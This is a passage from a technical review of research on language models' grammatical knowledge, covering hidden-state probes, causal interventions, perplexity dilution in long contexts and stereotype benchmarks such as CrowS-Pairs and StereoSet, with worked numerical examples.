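No threshold on string probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but a threshold on some feature of the hidden states might. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim looked for such a threshold in 25 open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, OLMo, Llama and Qwen3 families, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. All 25 models assign the grammatical sentence in BLiMP's pairs a higher probability more often than chance.

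### Fitting and testing the probe

Li and Kim ran each sentence through a model and took the final-layer hidden state of the last token, a punctuation mark. At that point the model has processed the whole sentence. A full stop and a question mark produce different hidden states whatever comes before them, so Li and Kim subtracted from each hidden state the average for its punctuation mark. They then computed the difference-of-means direction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and classified a new sentence as grammatical if its score along this direction was above zero.

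Li and Kim trained their probes on sentences from a collection of 4,066 examples that linguists had discussed in journal articles and a syntax textbook. In each of 100 runs, they fitted a probe on 1,600 randomly chosen sentences and tested it on BLiMP's 67 datasets, one for each grammatical contrast. The training sentences contain many kinds of error and don't follow BLiMP's templates, so a probe can't do well on BLiMP just by learning those templates.

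For comparison, Li and Kim also fitted probes after shuffling the grammaticality labels, which leaves nothing to learn. They count a probe as successful on a dataset if its accuracy is significantly higher than that of the shuffled probes and the average gap is at least 5%. They chose this margin after fitting probes to the token just before the error in each pair, where there is nothing to detect yet. Accuracy there ranged from 2.62% below the baseline to 1.65% above it.

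By this standard, the smallest model, Pythia-14m, succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets (9 of 67) and Qwen3-14B on 94.0% (63 of 67). Every model except Pythia-14m succeeded on at least 27. However, a probe can pass by being right only 56% of the time. In five of the strongest models, the successful English probes classified 66.6% of sentences correctly on average. These models do have the kind of threshold that critics of string probability asked for, but it misclassifies about one sentence in three.

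Li and Kim also tested whether the probe gives the grammatical sentence in each pair the higher score, as researchers do with string probability. On the same pairs, the probe's accuracy ranged from 13.4 percentage points below that of string probability to 6.89 points above it. The probe was furthest behind in small models and tended to match or beat string probability as models grew (the difference in accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of model size). These figures may understate what the hidden states contain, because Li and Kim used only the final layer.

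In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on hidden states to distinguish ordinary sentences from copies corrupted by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. Although real grammatical errors seldom look like this, the probes did better than string probability on three English benchmarks, including BLiMP. They chose the best layer for each model, and middle layers generally worked best.

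They also tested the English probes on other languages, including Dutch. In Gemma-2-9B, string probability was correct for 86% of matched Dutch pairs and the probe for 84%. When the researchers pooled the sentences, the AUC was 0.63 for string probability and 0.73 for the probe. Pairing already removes most of the confounds in string probability, so the probe helps more when there are no pairs.

Some BLiMP contrasts are easier to detect with the probe in nearly all of Li and Kim's models, and others are easier to detect with string probability. Li and Kim infer that grammatical information in the hidden states doesn't always reach the output probabilities, which would violate the readout assumption. Another possible explanation is that the information does reach the output, but the two sentences in those pairs express messages of very different probability. In that case, the matching assumption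 fails. Comparing the scores can't distinguish these explanations.

### When the error appears

Annotations in 40 of the BLiMP datasets mark the word after which an ungrammatical sentence has no grammatical continuation, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump". Probes fitted to hidden states at that word detected the error in all 25 models. Probes fitted one token earlier did not, even though paired sentences can already differ in wording by then.

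Li and Kim then fitted a probe to each of the 40 datasets and tested it on all 40. At the end of the sentence, leaving out tests within the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the share of successful probes by only 2.2% on average. This suggests that models do not encode each kind of error, such as agreement errors or misplaced uses of "ever", entirely separately. Probes were still more accurate on the phenomenon they were trained on. They also transferred better between datasets with similar vocabulary or sentence lengths, but accuracy remained well above the baseline after a statistical model removed the effect of these similarities.

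### Reversing the usual link with probability

To check that their probes weren't just detecting probability, Li and Kim fitted probes to a set of sentences that reversed the usual relation between probability and grammaticality. They drew the grammatical sentences from the least probable 20% available and the ungrammatical ones from the most probable 20%. The sentences came from BLiMP and a second benchmark, SCaMP, but never from the dataset being tested.

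If the hidden states encoded probability and nothing about grammar, the difference-of-means direction would point from probable to improbable sentences, and the probe would label improbable sentences grammatical. Its accuracy on ordinary test sentences would be at chance or below. A probe that relied partly on probability would lose some accuracy, because it would have learned to use that cue backwards.

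Accuracy hardly fell, dropping by at most 3.19 percentage points (in OLMo-2-7B), and in some models it rose, by up to 6.12 points. Except in the smallest models, nearly every probe that had succeeded when fitted to ordinary sentences also succeeded when fitted to the reversed ones. Li and Kim also did the opposite, fitting probes to probable grammatical sentences and improbable ungrammatical ones. This should have helped a probe that relied on probability, but accuracy changed by between −2.61 and +1.53 points.

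This is good evidence that the probes don't work by detecting the probability of the whole string. It also makes word frequency an unlikely explanation, since probable sentences tend to use common words. But an ungrammatical sentence can be probable overall and still contain one word that is very surprising in its context. The experiment doesn't reverse that local surprise, so a probe might still detect it.

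Wang and colleagues could partly recover information about probability from the hidden states. But in their six models, the correlation between log-probability and the grammaticality probe's score was only 0.09 to 0.47, depending on the model and benchmark. Adding log-probability as an input to the probe did not consistently improve its results. A hidden state can evidently carry information about both probability and grammaticality, along directions that overlap only partly.

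### Overlap with plausibility and truth

A sentence can also seem wrong because it is implausible or false, or because it describes something hard to imagine. Li and Kim assembled 26 datasets that contrast sentences on properties like these. Grammaticality probes succeeded in 11.2% of tests on these datasets, compared with 55.9% of tests on other grammatical contrasts. Probes fitted to the non-grammatical properties succeeded in 11.5% of tests on grammaticality. The overlap is therefore limited, and most of it comes from a few of the datasets.

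SCaMP allows a closer check because it has plausible and implausible versions of the same contrasts. In the implausible versions, verbs take subjects or objects of the wrong kind, so even the grammatical sentences are odd. If a probe fitted to the plausible versions detected general oddness, it should struggle to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in the implausible versions, but average accuracy fell by only 1.06 percentage points.

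Li and Kim then removed the shared part of the signal. If $\theta$ is the grammaticality direction and $\phi$ the direction for another property, such as plausibility, they subtracted from $\theta$ whatever lies along $\phi$:

$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{\theta \cdot \phi}{\phi \cdot \phi}\,\phi$$

For example, if $\theta$ is (2, 1) and $\phi$ is (0, 1), the result is (2, 0), which ignores the second number. Li and Kim removed the average direction for all 26 datasets from $\theta$, and separately removed whichever single direction was most similar to $\theta$. Performance barely changed in either case. When they instead removed the average of 26 directions from other grammaticality datasets, the probes could no longer distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, which confirms that removing the right direction can destroy a signal.

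Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using pairs of grammatical sentences in which only one is plausible. Their grammaticality probe was considerably worse than string probability at identifying the plausible sentence. The two studies make it hard to explain the probes' success by plausibility alone, but neither can rule out that the probes rely on some other property that no dataset tests for.

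### The limits of probing

Linear probes have been the dominant method for finding features in language models, as *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) notes, citing a 2022 review by Yonatan Belinkov. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks, which check for memorisation by giving each word a random label that stays the same throughout.

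*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points. Hewitt and Liang found that on part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on), linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

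Li and Kim's shuffled labels measure the accuracy to expect by chance, but not how much a probe can memorise. Memorisation is a smaller worry in their case because a difference-of-means probe uses only two averages, and they tested it on a different benchmark from the one they fitted it on.

Control tasks rely on Hewitt and Liang's assumption that hidden states contain no information about random labels, so that only the probe can learn them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption because its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That gap made the probe look like the least selective in the study, although the other tests had suggested it was the most selective. The probe possibly scored so well on random labels because a hidden state usually encodes which word it belongs to, and a probe needs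 only that to look up the word's label.

A control task also doesn't protect against features correlated with the concept. According to *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), such a feature can lift a probe above chance even when the representation doesn't contain the concept, and the probe's accuracy rises with the strength of the correlation. Li and Kim's experiments with probability and plausibility address this problem for the correlated properties they tested.

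Finding the right concept with a probe doesn't establish that the model uses it. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) studied verb bias, the degree to which a verb favours one sentence structure over another, in vectors extracted from large language models. When they edited the vectors to change a verb's bias, the models' preferred structures changed accordingly. The same vectors also encoded error signals that could in principle help the models adapt to examples in their prompts, but these signals had no causal effect on the models' output.

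### Changing syntactic features inside the model

Arora and colleagues built CausalGym to test whether interventions on hidden states change a model's predictions. They adapted 28 tasks from SyntaxGym and added one of their own. Each task pairs two grammatical openings that require different next words. For example, changing only the subject of "The author near the senators" from singular to plural changes the required next word from "is" to "are".

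The researchers run both openings through the model and choose a layer and a position. Call the hidden state from the singular opening $b$ and the one from the plural opening $s$. Along a chosen direction $a$, scaled to length 1, they replace the value in $b$ with the value in $s$ and leave everything else alone:

$$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a$$

If $b$ is (2, 1), $s$ is (−3, 4) and $a$ is (1, 0), the new hidden state $b'$ is (−3, 1). The model then continues from $b'$. If the direction encodes whether the subject is singular or plural and the model uses it, "are" should become more probable and "is" less probable, although the subject in the text is still "author".

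Arora and colleagues measure the effect as the natural logarithm of the factor by which the intervention changes the odds between the two words. If "is" goes from nine times as probable as "are" to one-ninth as probable, the odds change by a factor of 81 and the effect is 4.39. The table gives the average effects in Pythia-6.9B over all 29 tasks, which include agreement and filler-gap sentences (in which a phrase such as "who" stands at the front and leaves a gap later on).

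| Direction | Average effect (log odds) | Effect after subtracting a control task |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to change the output | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Moving a hidden state along the difference-of-means direction changed the odds by a factor of about 18 (assuming the logarithms are natural), while moving it along a random direction barely changed them. This is strong evidence that the model uses the features, because Arora and colleagues computed the direction from average hidden states, without any information about its effect on the output.

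Distributed alignment search (DAS) had the largest effect. It trains a direction to produce the desired next word, which makes it powerful but harder to interpret. In a control task, the researchers replaced the correct words with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give", and DAS could often produce those too. It also found effects in an untrained model. When the researchers subtracted the control result, DAS had a smaller effect than the linear probe or the difference of means.

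*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) uses distributed alignment search (DAS) to test whether a model handles different filler-gap sentences in the same way. After "I know who the man liked", the sentence can end, because "who" is the object of "liked". After "I know that the man liked", an object such as "him" has to follow. The researchers trained a direction to switch the model between these two predictions, then applied that direction to other constructions, such as "It was clear that the man liked".

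They tested seven constructions in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. In single-clause sentences, directions trained on one set of constructions changed predictions in others significantly more than in either of two control tasks. One control was subject-verb agreement, and the other used verbs with and without objects, where the choice is again between a full stop and "him". The second control was needed because DAS might simply have learned to make a full stop more likely. Transfer was weaker when one sentence was about a person and the other about a thing, and it was poor from single-clause to two-clause sentences. The constructions seem to share part of a mechanism in these models rather than follow one uniform rule.

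These interventions changed the number of a subject or the presence of a gap, and Arora and colleagues deliberately used only grammatical openings. Neither study changed a general signal that a sentence is ungrammatical. Li and Kim found a direction that carries such a signal but didn't intervene on it.

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, searched more directly for the separate grammaticality variable in Hu and colleagues' account of string probability. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a hidden state as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. In six models, they identified the features that were more active on BLiMP's ungrammatical sentences than on its grammatical ones, set them to zero and recomputed each sentence's log-probability. If these features lower the probability of ungrammatical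 sentences, removing them should make those sentences more probable and barely change the probability of grammatical ones.

Ungrammatical sentences did become more probable. The effect was significantly larger than that of removing random features in 6 to 13 of the 13 grammatical phenomena, depending on the model. But grammatical sentences often became more probable too, as in these examples from GPT-2:

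| Phenomenon | Change for ungrammatical sentences | Change for grammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Filler-gap dependencies | +0.59 | +0.20 |
| Quantifiers | +0.44 | +0.13 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Subject-verb agreement | +0.26 | +0.23 |

For subject-verb agreement, removing the features affected grammatical and ungrammatical sentences almost equally, which suggests that the features track something like general fluency. For filler-gap dependencies, the removal affected ungrammatical sentences about three times as much as grammatical ones. The grammatical sentences were ahead by 0.08 on average before the removal, but the ungrammatical ones were ahead by 0.31 afterwards.

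Hardy and Padó regard their overall result as negative. Only one phenomenon in one model, GPT-2, significantly met all three of their criteria in the same layer: a rise for ungrammatical sentences, stability for grammatical ones and a preferential effect on the ungrammatical. The last criterion is stricter than it sounds because, as they calculate it, ungrammatical sentences must end up more probable on average than grammatical ones. Determiner-noun agreement fails this test in GPT-2, even though the removal affected ungrammatical sentences about four times as much, because the grammatical sentences started out much more probable.

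The criterion that grammatical sentences stay stable doesn't have this problem, and most of the tests failed it too. Hardy and Padó suggest that their score may have selected the wrong features, that the autoencoders may have merged the relevant features with others, or that the signal may be spread over several layers. If it is spread out, removing features from one layer at a time would leave much of it intact.

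## Which words carry the probability difference

When two sentences differ in one word, a researcher naturally assumes that this word accounts for the difference in their probabilities. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* by calculating how much of the difference falls on the distinguishing words, which they call pivotal tokens.

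Prins and colleagues put both sentences of a pair into one prompt and label each. The correct prompt labels "Katherine can't help herself" grammatical and "Katherine can't help himself" ungrammatical. The incorrect prompt swaps the sentences but not the labels, so both labels are false. The pivotal tokens are "herself" and "himself". A model gets the item right if the correct prompt has the lower perplexity. If the model is right for the right reason, they expect most of the difference to fall on the pivotal tokens.

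### Two measures of the pivotal share

The perplexity of a single token is the inverse of its probability, $1/p$. Prins and colleagues compare each token with the same token in the other prompt, wherever its sentence has moved to. Let $d_i$ be the perplexity of token $i$ in the incorrect prompt minus its perplexity in the correct one, and let $D$ be the sum of all the differences with their signs ignored, $D = \sum_i |d_i|$. For a set $K$ of pivotal tokens, the plain proportion is

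$$\frac{\sum_{i \in K} |d_i|}{D}$$

This measure ignores whether the pivotal tokens favour the correct prompt or the incorrect one, and it depends on how many other tokens there are. The normalised proportion is meant to fix both problems. It keeps the signs, averages over the pivotal tokens, and subtracts the contribution of a typical token:

$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i \in K} \frac{d_i}{D} \;-\; \operatorname{median}_i\left(\frac{d_i}{D}\right)$$

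Here is an example with invented numbers and prompts shortened to six tokens:

| Token | Perplexity, correct prompt | Perplexity, incorrect prompt | Difference | Share of $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label "grammatical" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Katherine" (before "herself") | 10 | 2 | −8 | −0.200 |
| "herself" | 2 | 7 | +5 | +0.125 |
| Label "ungrammatical" | 2 | 6 | +4 | +0.100 |
| "Katherine" (before "himself") | 2 | 10 | +8 | +0.200 |
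| "himself" | 5 | 20 | +15 | +0.375 |

The absolute differences add up to 40, and the two pivotal tokens contribute 20 of that, so the plain proportion is 0.50. The pivotal tokens' average share is 0.25, and subtracting the median share of 0.11 gives a normalised proportion of 0.14.

### What the four models did

Prins and colleagues tested the base versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on five tasks. Two come from BLiMP, a collection of grammatical minimal pairs. One of these tests pronouns like "herself", and the other tests whether a verb has a living agent ("Amanda was respected by some waitresses" rather than "some picture"). The third task uses pairs of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences, and the fourth uses pairs in which one sentence is ambiguous. The fifth checks the method with 250 pairs of strings of made-up words, identical except that one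 string in each pair has a real word in place of a made-up one. For every pair, the researchers averaged accuracy over eight prompts (four wordings, each with the sentences in both orders).

The check worked as intended, with most of the perplexity difference falling on the real word, even though accuracy was high when the all-nonsense string came first and dropped when it came second. However, the normalised proportion peaked at about 0.6 rather than 1. Prins and colleagues suggest that made-up words have such low and unstable probabilities that a real word nearby can shift them.

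On the other tasks, accuracy didn't track the share of the probability difference that came from pivotal tokens. The models scored well on pronouns and ambiguity even though the difference wasn't concentrated on those tokens as expected. By the normalised measure, pivotal tokens explained at most half of the difference on both BLiMP tasks and on stereotypes, but all of it for some ambiguous pairs. Full stops also accounted for some of the difference. Their share was small on the BLiMP tasks, and smaller in Mistral than in the other three models, while on stereotypes they contributed in all four. Prins and colleagues conclude that the models rely on cues other than the expected linguistic ones, and that benchmark accuracy overstates linguistic skill.

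### Does a spread-out difference mean a wrong mechanism?

The figure of "at most half" is less informative than it looks, because 0.5 is the highest score the published formula allows for a BLiMP pair. Each pair has two pivotal words, and their shares of $D$ can't add up to more than 1, so their average can't exceed 0.5. Subtracting the median can't raise that limit in a prompt of ordinary length. Even a model that put the whole difference on "herself" and "himself" would score 0.5. The stereotype pairs also typically have two pivotal words, and so the same maximum. The plain proportion doesn't have this limit, and by that measure too some of the difference fell on other tokens, so the general finding still holds.

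Part of that remainder probably comes from repetition. The two sentences in each prompt open with the same words, which a language model can predict easily the second time. The sentence with "herself" comes first in the correct prompt and second in the incorrect one, so its opening words are new in one prompt and repeated in the other. In the example, "Katherine" has a perplexity of 10 at first mention and 2 at second mention in both prompts. The resulting differences between the prompts cancel in the perplexity of the whole prompt. But because $D$ ignores signs, these differences make up 16 of its 40 points, even though they have nothing to do with grammar.

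Surprisal would avoid this problem, because signed differences in surprisal add up exactly to the difference in log-probability. In the example, the incorrect prompt has 3.74 nats more surprisal than the correct one, and 2.64 of those nats, or 71%, come from the pivotal tokens. Prins and colleagues rejected surprisal because the logarithm dampens the spikes they wanted to detect. Without the logarithm, however, tokens with low probability in both prompts can dominate the result. A token's perplexity changes by 500 when its probability rises twofold from 0.001 to 0.002, but by only 18 when its probability falls tenfold from 0.5 to 0.05.

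The main difficulty with the conclusion would remain even with a better measure. In a model that reads from left to right, changing a word legitimately alters the probability of every word after it. For example, Marvin and Linzen use sentences beginning "No students have ever" and "Most students have ever". A model that had learned the rule perfectly would give "ever" a different probability in each, even though the word itself is unchanged.

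Full stops can carry grammatical information in the same way. "Amanda was respected by some picture" only becomes wrong at the full stop, because the next word could have been "editors". A model that has learned that "respect" requires a living agent should therefore assign the full stop a low probability. Even the second label can carry information. If the prompt labels "Katherine can't help himself" as grammatical, a model that detects the mistake should assign a lower probability to the words "ungrammatical counterpart" that follow.

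The mismatch between accuracy and pivotal share is also weak evidence about mechanisms. Accuracy depends only on which prompt has the lower perplexity, while the pivotal share, taken as a plain proportion, depends only on where the differences lie. Two models could solve the task in the same way but have different pivotal shares because one is better at predicting repeated text.

A simple further test would add a second subject. Suppose that when the subject is Katherine, "himself" raises the surprisal of the following full stop by 0.4 nats compared with "herself". If it does the same when the subject is John, the effect comes from the word "himself", not from agreement. If the effect reverses for John, the full stop's surprisal depends on whether the subject and pronoun match.

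An intervention on the hidden states could then test the mechanism. Researchers would find a direction that encodes this match, change the hidden state at "himself" only along that direction, and check whether the later tokens take on the probabilities they have after "herself". If changing a direction for word frequency had that effect instead, the model would be relying on the wrong cue. Prins and colleagues ran neither test, so their results show that the difference is spread out but not what causes it.

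The results are also weak evidence about minimal pairs scored without labels. In "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", only the pronoun and the punctuation after it can differ in probability. The labelled prompts also depend on the model having learned what "grammatical" means, which makes them closer to the questions that Hu and Levy found to be a poor substitute for scoring sentences directly. The location assumption is most likely to fail when the pivotal word comes early and a lot of text follows it.

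### Dilution by averaging

Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a text, so it can hide a large change in the probability of one word. If the probability of one token falls by a factor of $r$ in a text of $n$ tokens, and nothing else changes, the perplexity is multiplied by $r^{1/n}$. A tenfold drop therefore raises perplexity by 78% in a 4-token text, about 6% in a 40-token text, and 0.007% in a 32,768-token document.

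Dilution matters when researchers judge the size of a perplexity difference, or when they take similar perplexities on long texts as evidence that models have similar abilities.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme case of this, using a task in which a model has to copy a string of zeros and ones. With the usual ways of encoding position, changing one bit in a very long input barely changes a transformer's predictions. A model that confidently copies a long string of zeros will therefore also produce only zeros when the last bit of the input is a one. Its copy is then wrong, but the average surprisal of the correct answer still approaches zero as the string grows.

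If the model is certain of 999 zeros and gives the one that follows them a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity of the whole sequence is 1.009. Veličković and colleagues found that perplexity also converges toward 1 in a small transformer trained to copy and, with more noise, in Gemma-3-4B.

### Key tokens in long documents

Most words in a long text are predictable from the few sentences before them. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* therefore suggested that perplexity may measure only how well a model handles this local information, although developers have often cited low perplexity on long texts as evidence that a model can use all of a long input. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) attributed the problem to the way perplexity averages over all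 words.

In the LongEval test, a model has to find a number somewhere in a long prompt and repeat it. As the prompt grew from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, the accuracy of the model CLEX-7B fell from 82% to 24%. Its perplexity on the tokens of the number rose from 1.31 to 2.59, but its perplexity on the rest of the answer, which has fixed wording, barely changed, from 2.22 to 2.24.

Ordinary documents don't come with marked answers, so Fang and colleagues needed another way to find the tokens that depend on distant text. They have a strong model predict each token twice, once from the full context $l$ and once from only the last 4,096 tokens, $s$. A token counts as a key token if it meets two conditions:

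$$\log P(x \mid l) - \log P(x \mid s) > 2 \quad \text{and} \quad \log P(x \mid l) > -2$$

The full context must make the token at least 7.4 times as probable and bring its probability above 0.135. A token that goes from 0.02 to 0.5 qualifies. One that goes from 0.0001 to 0.01 does not qualify because it remains hard to predict, even though its probability rises by a larger factor. On LongEval, where the right answer is known, the first criterion alone separated answer tokens from the others with 85.6% accuracy, and the two together with 98.2%.

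The resulting measure, LongPPL, is perplexity calculated over only the key tokens. Fang and colleagues computed it on 50 government reports, using Qwen2-72B-Instruct to choose the tokens, and compared it with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. Because lower perplexity should go with higher scores, a perfect measure would have a correlation of −1 with those scores.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
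|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on all tokens | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Perplexity on repeated word sequences | −0.44 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The second row tests whether LongPPL merely picks out phrases that have already occurred in the document, and the low correlations suggest that it doesn't. Replacing the 72-billion-parameter evaluator with Llama-3.1-8B left the correlations almost unchanged. But when each model selected its own key tokens, nearly all of them got similar scores, between 1.64 and 1.92, and the measure no longer distinguished good models from bad ones. Dropping the second criterion also eliminated the correlation. The method therefore needs a capable outside model to select the key tokens.

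Training also provides some causal evidence. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on books, giving more weight to tokens that benefit from distant context. After 100 steps, its LongEval accuracy was 46%, compared with 24% after ordinary fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned it on scientific papers instead, the weighting improved accuracy by at most two points.

*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) used the same kind of selection on 10,000 government reports and found that key tokens make up only 1.42% of all tokens. If every key token became ten times less likely, LongPPL would rise tenfold, but ordinary perplexity would rise by only 3.3%. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the context lowered the perplexity of more than 40% of tokens in almost all settings. This is compatible with key tokens being rare if many tokens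 gain a little from distant text and very few gain a lot.

### Challenges to the long-context result

Fang and colleagues list perplexities for only nine models. If the correlations come from those nine, a rough 95% interval for LongPPL's correlation of −0.96 is −0.99 to −0.82, which is still strong. The interval for ordinary perplexity's correlation of −0.18 is −0.75 to 0.55. The data therefore support LongPPL much better than they support the claim that ordinary perplexity is unrelated to long-context ability.

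The nine models also have different tokenizers, so their ordinary perplexities aren't on a common scale. The two Qwen models and Phi-3-small have three of the four highest perplexities (4.82 to 5.29) but middling LongPPL scores, as we would expect if their vocabularies divide the same text into fewer, longer tokens. The different tokenizers, rather than dilution, may explain some of the missing correlation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) discusses a finding that fits this explanation. Lu and colleagues extended the context of a single base model in different ways and found that ordinary perplexity tracked long-context performance.

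LongPPL is often unstable when it averages over very few tokens, and it occasionally spikes to extremely large values, so *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips documents with fewer than ten key tokens. It also has no advantage where distant context doesn't matter. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares ways of writing out reasoning steps. The reasoning chains were short, so there was little dilution for LongPPL to correct, and two versions of it had correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 with how well the strategies worked, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

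Veličković and colleagues accept that LongPPL would largely avoid the averaging problem in their copying task, but they argue that perplexity has a further fault that choosing better tokens can't remove. It combines how often a model is right with how confident it is. Take a task with two possible answers and a model that always gives its preferred answer the probability $c$. If that answer is right in a fraction $a$ of cases, the average surprisal is

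$$-a \log c - (1 - a)\log(1 - c)$$

A model that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a perplexity of 1.60. A model that is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.85 has a perplexity of 1.53. The less accurate model has the lower perplexity because the other model's confident mistakes raise its perplexity sharply. This would happen even if every token in the test were a key token.

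## Stereotypes measured by sentence probability

Researchers also use sentence pairs to test language models for social stereotypes. If a model gives a stereotyping sentence a higher probability than a matched sentence that doesn't stereotype, they conclude that it has learned the stereotype. The sentences in a good grammatical minimal pair share a message, so the probability of that message largely cancels when they are compared. But a sentence about women and an otherwise identical sentence about men have different messages, so the difference in their probabilities depends partly on how often people write about each group, regardless of what they say about it.

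### Two ways of writing a pair

Two collections from 2020 established the approach, and *DebiasRAG* (2026), which proposes a method for reducing bias, still uses both as standard benchmarks. For the first, *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers in the United States to write a sentence that expresses or violates a stereotype about a historically disadvantaged group. The workers then copied the sentence and changed only the words that identify the group, so that it described an advantaged one. "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics" became "People who live in mansions are alcoholics". Five other workers checked each pair, which stayed in the collection if at least three of the six people, including the writer, accepted it. Of 2,000 pairs, 1,508 remained, covering nine kinds of bias.

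*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) keeps the group fixed and varies how it is described. "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" can be completed with "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) or "fish" (unrelated). In half of the 16,995 items, the three options are whole sentences that follow a sentence about the group.

### Which words count towards the score

For fill-in-the-blank items, Nadeem and colleagues scored BERT on the probability of the missing word and GPT-2 on the average log-probability per token of the whole sentence. The stereotype score, $ss$, is the percentage of items on which the stereotype beats the anti-stereotype, averaged over the target groups. The ideal is 50. The unrelated option provides a language modelling score, $lms$, the percentage of comparisons in which a meaningful option beats a meaningless one. A third score combines them:

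$$\mathrm{icat} = lms \times \frac{\min(ss,\ 100 - ss)}{50}$$

The largest GPT-2 model tested had an $lms$ of 88.3 and an $ss$ of 60.1, which gives a combined score of 70.5. The smallest had 83.6 and 56.4, which gives about 73. The larger model predicted language better but had a lower combined score because it preferred stereotypes more often.

Nangia and colleagues objected that scoring the words that differ favours whichever word is more common. They scored only the words that the two sentences share. Their models were masked models like BERT, which don't provide an ordinary log-probability for a sentence. The usual substitute is the pseudo-log-likelihood, which *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) defines as

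$$\mathrm{PLL}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid s \setminus w_i)$$

The researcher hides one token $w_i$ at a time, records the log-probability the model gives it in view of all the others, and adds up the results. The total isn't the log-probability of the sentence, because the model sees later words as well as earlier ones and each word helps to predict the others. For CrowS-Pairs, Nangia and colleagues never hide the words that differ. If $U$ is the set of shared tokens and $M$ the set of tokens that identify the group, the score is

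$$\mathrm{score}(S) = \sum_{u \in U} \log P(u \mid U \setminus u,\ M)$$

The stereotyping sentence got the higher score in 60.5% of pairs for BERT, 64.1% for RoBERTa and 67.0% for ALBERT.

Which words are scored can matter as much as which model is tested. RoBERTa-large received 54.4 on StereoSet's fill-in-the-blank items when Nadeem and colleagues scored the missing word, and 60.8 when Nangia and colleagues scored the words that the paired sentences share. The two groups used different portions of the dataset, so differences between the items may explain some of the gap.

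### A preference without a stereotype

Nangia and colleagues illustrate the frequency problem with "John ran into his old football friend" and "Shaniqua ran into her old football friend". Take a left-to-right model that has no association between either name and football. With invented surprisals in nats, its scores might look like this:

| Words | "John" sentence | "Shaniqua" sentence |
|---|---|---|
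| "John" / "Shaniqua" | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| "ran into" | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| "his" / "her" | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| "old football friend" | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Whole sentence | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Shared words only | 16.0 | 16.0 |

The model assigns the first sentence 200 times the probability of the second, only because John is the more common name. The same difference would appear if both people had gone to the dentist. Scoring only the shared words gives a tie, which is the correct result.

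The probability of a whole sentence combines two things, the probability of the group words and the probability of the rest given those words:

$$\log \frac{P(S_1)}{P(S_2)} = \log \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)} + \log \frac{P(U \mid M_1)}{P(U \mid M_2)}$$

Only the second term can reveal a stereotype. In the example, the first term is 5.3 nats in John's favour. If the model associated football with Shaniqua strongly enough to favour her sentence by 1 nat on the second term, the whole-sentence score would still favour John's sentence by 4.3 nats.

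Scoring only the shared words doesn't remove every effect of frequency. Nangia and colleagues acknowledge that a model's representation of a very rare name may be uninformative, although they expect the spelling to help, since "Laquisha" shares pieces with more common names. An unfamiliar name could also make a model less certain of every word that follows, which would lower the probability of the shared words even without a stereotype.

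The correction is also hard to apply to left-to-right models, which now dominate. One CrowS-Pairs sentence describes a discovery "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and its partner changes "female" to "male". A left-to-right model can assign different probabilities only to the shared words after the changed one, which here are "astrophysicist" and anything that follows it. Nangia and colleagues knew of no tractable way to estimate the probability the correction needs in such models and left the problem to later work. *MASCRDM* (2026) adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so its score again depends on how common the group's name is.

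*The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) proposes adding a second pair of sentences with a different attribute. For example, "Boys are good at math" and "Girls are good at math" might be supplemented with the same two sentences using "bad" instead of "good". If "boys" is more probable than "girls" at the start of any sentence, this raises the difference within each pair by the same amount, so subtracting one difference from the other removes the effect. The paper also proposes a score based on mutual information, which measures the strength of the association between group and attribute but not its direction.

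### Faulty pairs

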